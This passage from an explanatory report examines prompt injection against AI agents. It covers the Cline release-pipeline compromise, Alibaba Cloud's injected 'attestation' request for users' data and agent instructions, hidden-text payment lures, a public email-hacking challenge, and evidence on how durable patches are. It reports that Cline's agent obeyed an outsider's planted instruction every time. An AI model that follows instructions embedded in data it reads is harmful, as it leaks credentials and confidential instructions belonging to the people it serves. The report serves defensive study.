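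Cline removed the sorting agent and said any future one would have read-only access and no shell. It also stopped its release jobs from using the cache, and replaced the long-lived npm credential with a system that doesn't need a stored one. The first change is capability removal, and it would have prevented the attack if Cline had made it in January. By 9 February it was too late, because the attacker apparently already had the credential and could use it until someone revoked it.

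Cline left the flaw open for 39 days after Khan's first report, so the attacker did not have to get around a fix that closed one route. The suspicious failures began 30 days into that period. Even a narrow repair in early January, such as keeping the release job away from the shared cache, would probably have protected the credentials from this attack. Willison also blamed Cline's slow response.

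### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to its customers' agents

On the night before 1 December 2026, a developer had an AI agent query his Alibaba Cloud account through the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour, some queries returned a long error message in English, written for the agent. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), it asked the agent to send back:

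- the computer's login name and the email address attached to the developer's code;
- its public IP address and, where relevant, its cloud provider and region;
- the agent's name and model, taken from the computer's settings;
- the address of the project's code repository;
- the agent's task, instructions, limits and tools.

His queries did not need any of this. The message called the request an "attestation", threatened to reject the agent if it refused, and promised that further queries would work if it complied (Cornelißen, 2026, in *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection*). The message resembles the false security check that Paul used on Claude.

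The developer sent nothing and investigated where the message came from. The server had a valid certificate for Alibaba's own domain, and the message appeared only when a request included the exact label of the official tool. These findings make an outside attacker unlikely, but they come from one person's computer, and another forum user could not reproduce the message.

On 2 December Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the prompt. It said that frequent calls from an AI agent had triggered an anti-abuse measure, and that it would use the details only for security. It promised to take such measures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts. Alibaba has not explained why a single request could trigger the message or said whether any agent sent data. There is no public evidence that one did.

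Whatever its motive, Alibaba used prompt injection to seek data it had no evident right to. It asked the customer's agent for its instructions, which may describe confidential work, without asking the customer. A cloud provider does have good reasons to look for automated abuse, and it can already see the IP address of anyone who contacts it.

An allowlist would not have helped, because the return address was on a domain the tool needed for its ordinary work. Anthropic's account check for Claude Cowork would not have helped either, because the site's owner wanted the data. Information-flow control could have blocked the transfer if its policy allowed Alibaba to receive cloud queries but not the agent's instructions or local settings. It would also have had to treat messages from an official service as untrusted, which a developer might not think to do.

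The only known change is Alibaba's promise about its own behaviour, so an agent that would have answered the prompt on 1 December may still answer a similar prompt from another service. Another service may already have sent one. About 40 minutes before the developer's queries failed, the security researcher James Kettle published the same text, which a website he was testing had sent to his AI tool. Nobody has confirmed a connection between the two cases.

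### Criminal attempts and a public challenge

Criminals have also begun to target agents. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection. These reports are good evidence of intent, but finding hidden instructions on a website does not prove that an agent followed them. The sites Zscaler found were also designed to obtain payments, which a vendor cannot prevent by closing routes for data.

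Reports of successful attacks come far more often from researchers' demonstrations than from real incidents. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four teams that had successfully attacked AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July.

One public experiment suggests that most people would find such attacks difficult. Fernando Irarrázaval invited anyone to email his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to trick it into revealing a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secrets never leaked (Irarrázaval, 2026, *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*). The assistant's only special protection was a short list of rules, such as never running commands from an email.

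The conditions favoured the assistant, however. Irarrázaval had told it not to reply, though it was able to, so attackers got little feedback for improving their emails. After about 500 emails, it noted in its memory that it was probably facing an organised exercise. It also read emails in batches at first, and an obvious attack early in a batch made it suspicious of the rest. Irarrázaval later gave each email a fresh context to prevent this.

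Cline's agent ran on the previous version of the same model, and it followed Khan's instruction every time. A criminal would ask a programming agent to install a package, which is a routine step, rather than ask for a file of secrets, which is plainly suspicious coming from a stranger.

### What outsiders cannot see

Both of the year's main incidents left traces that outsiders could see. Khan could watch Cline's release jobs fail, and the altered package appeared on a public site. Alibaba's message interrupted a developer's work. But if an attacker stole Maya's appointment date, she would have almost nothing to notice, and the remaining evidence would be in logs that belong to the assistant's vendor or the attacker.

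A vendor can search its logs for a route that a researcher has reported, but searching for a route nobody has described is much harder. If an agent runs on a user's own computer, the vendor may never see the network traffic from the agent's commands, so it may have no logs to search. Cornelißen advises developers who use agents with cloud tools to search their own transcripts and network logs for the distinctive wording of Alibaba's message.

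The absence of public cases proves little about how many thefts have occurred, by the same calculation used for auto mode's 720 test attempts. If each theft independently had a 1 percent chance of becoming public, 100 thefts would have about a 37 percent chance of all staying secret, and that chance would fall to 5 percent only at about 300 thefts. The 1 percent figure is invented, but the true chance could well be low for leaks that consist of a few ordinary web requests.

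Google has had the same difficulty with attacks on phones. Zero-click attacks need no action from the victim. Nobody publicly reported a new one in real use in 2022, but Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) says the company knew that several attackers were using them. They are hard to detect because they are brief, often show the victim nothing and go directly to their target. EchoLeak and ReLeak were similar in that the victim did not have to open the attacker's email.

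The disclosures are also a selective sample. Researchers tend to test well-known products, and several of the companies that found leaks in Copilot sell protection for AI systems. They publish successful bypasses but have little reason to publish failed attempts on a repaired product, so route fixes look less durable than they are. But criminals who find a bypass will keep it secret, which makes the fixes look more durable. Nobody knows how large either effect is, so counting published bypasses doesn't show what share of route fixes fail.

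### Variants of patched flaws in ordinary software

Google has better data on how attackers respond to repairs in ordinary software. It keeps a list of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor has released a fix, and checks how many are variants of earlier flaws. Stone (2022), writing for Google's research team Project Zero, counted 18 zero-days in 2022 up to 15 June. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched, and four of those were variants of zero-days from 2021. For the whole year, Google counted 17 variants among 41 zero-days, or 41 percent, up from 25 percent in 2020.

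According to Stone, some of the earlier patches failed because vendors blocked the path that a demonstration used but left the underlying fault, which attackers then reached by another path. An Apple patch checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small. In two other cases, later changes to the software undid an old repair. Stone concluded that more thorough patches and tests could have prevented at least half of the 18.

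Google considers a patch complete only if it stops every way of exploiting the flaw and covers every place where the flaw occurs. OpenAI's first fix for ShadowLeak did not meet the first condition, because Babo could still send data by choosing among prepared addresses. Microsoft's handling of Reprompt did not meet the second, because the same kind of link still worked in the business version of Copilot.

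The 41 percent figure is the share of exploited zero-days that were variants. It doesn't measure the chance that a patch will fail, because it excludes the many patches that attackers never bypassed. If vendors had patched 5,000 flaws and attackers had found variants of 17, only 0.3 percent of the patches would have failed in this way. The comparison shows that real attackers return to repaired flaws, but not how often they will do so with agents.

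Agents that run on a vendor's servers are easier to protect than phones in one respect, because the vendor can fix them directly. In October 2022 the chip designer ARM released a fix for a flaw in its graphics software. Attackers were using the flaw on Android phones in November, but Android did not include the fix until April 2023. Microsoft repaired the ReLeak flaws on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Programs that users install themselves, such as Cline, don't have this advantage.

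Fixing a flaw that a researcher reports can also stop attacks nobody has detected. Google found that researchers and attackers were increasingly discovering the same flaws, so a fix often breaks someone else's attack. Separate parties find the same flaws in agents too, as Anthropic said it already knew of the route that Paul reported.

Apple's programmers could fix the underlying flaw by adding the missing size check. Developers of agents have no equivalent fix for a model that treats data as instructions, so after they close one route, an attacker can exploit the same weakness through any route that remains.
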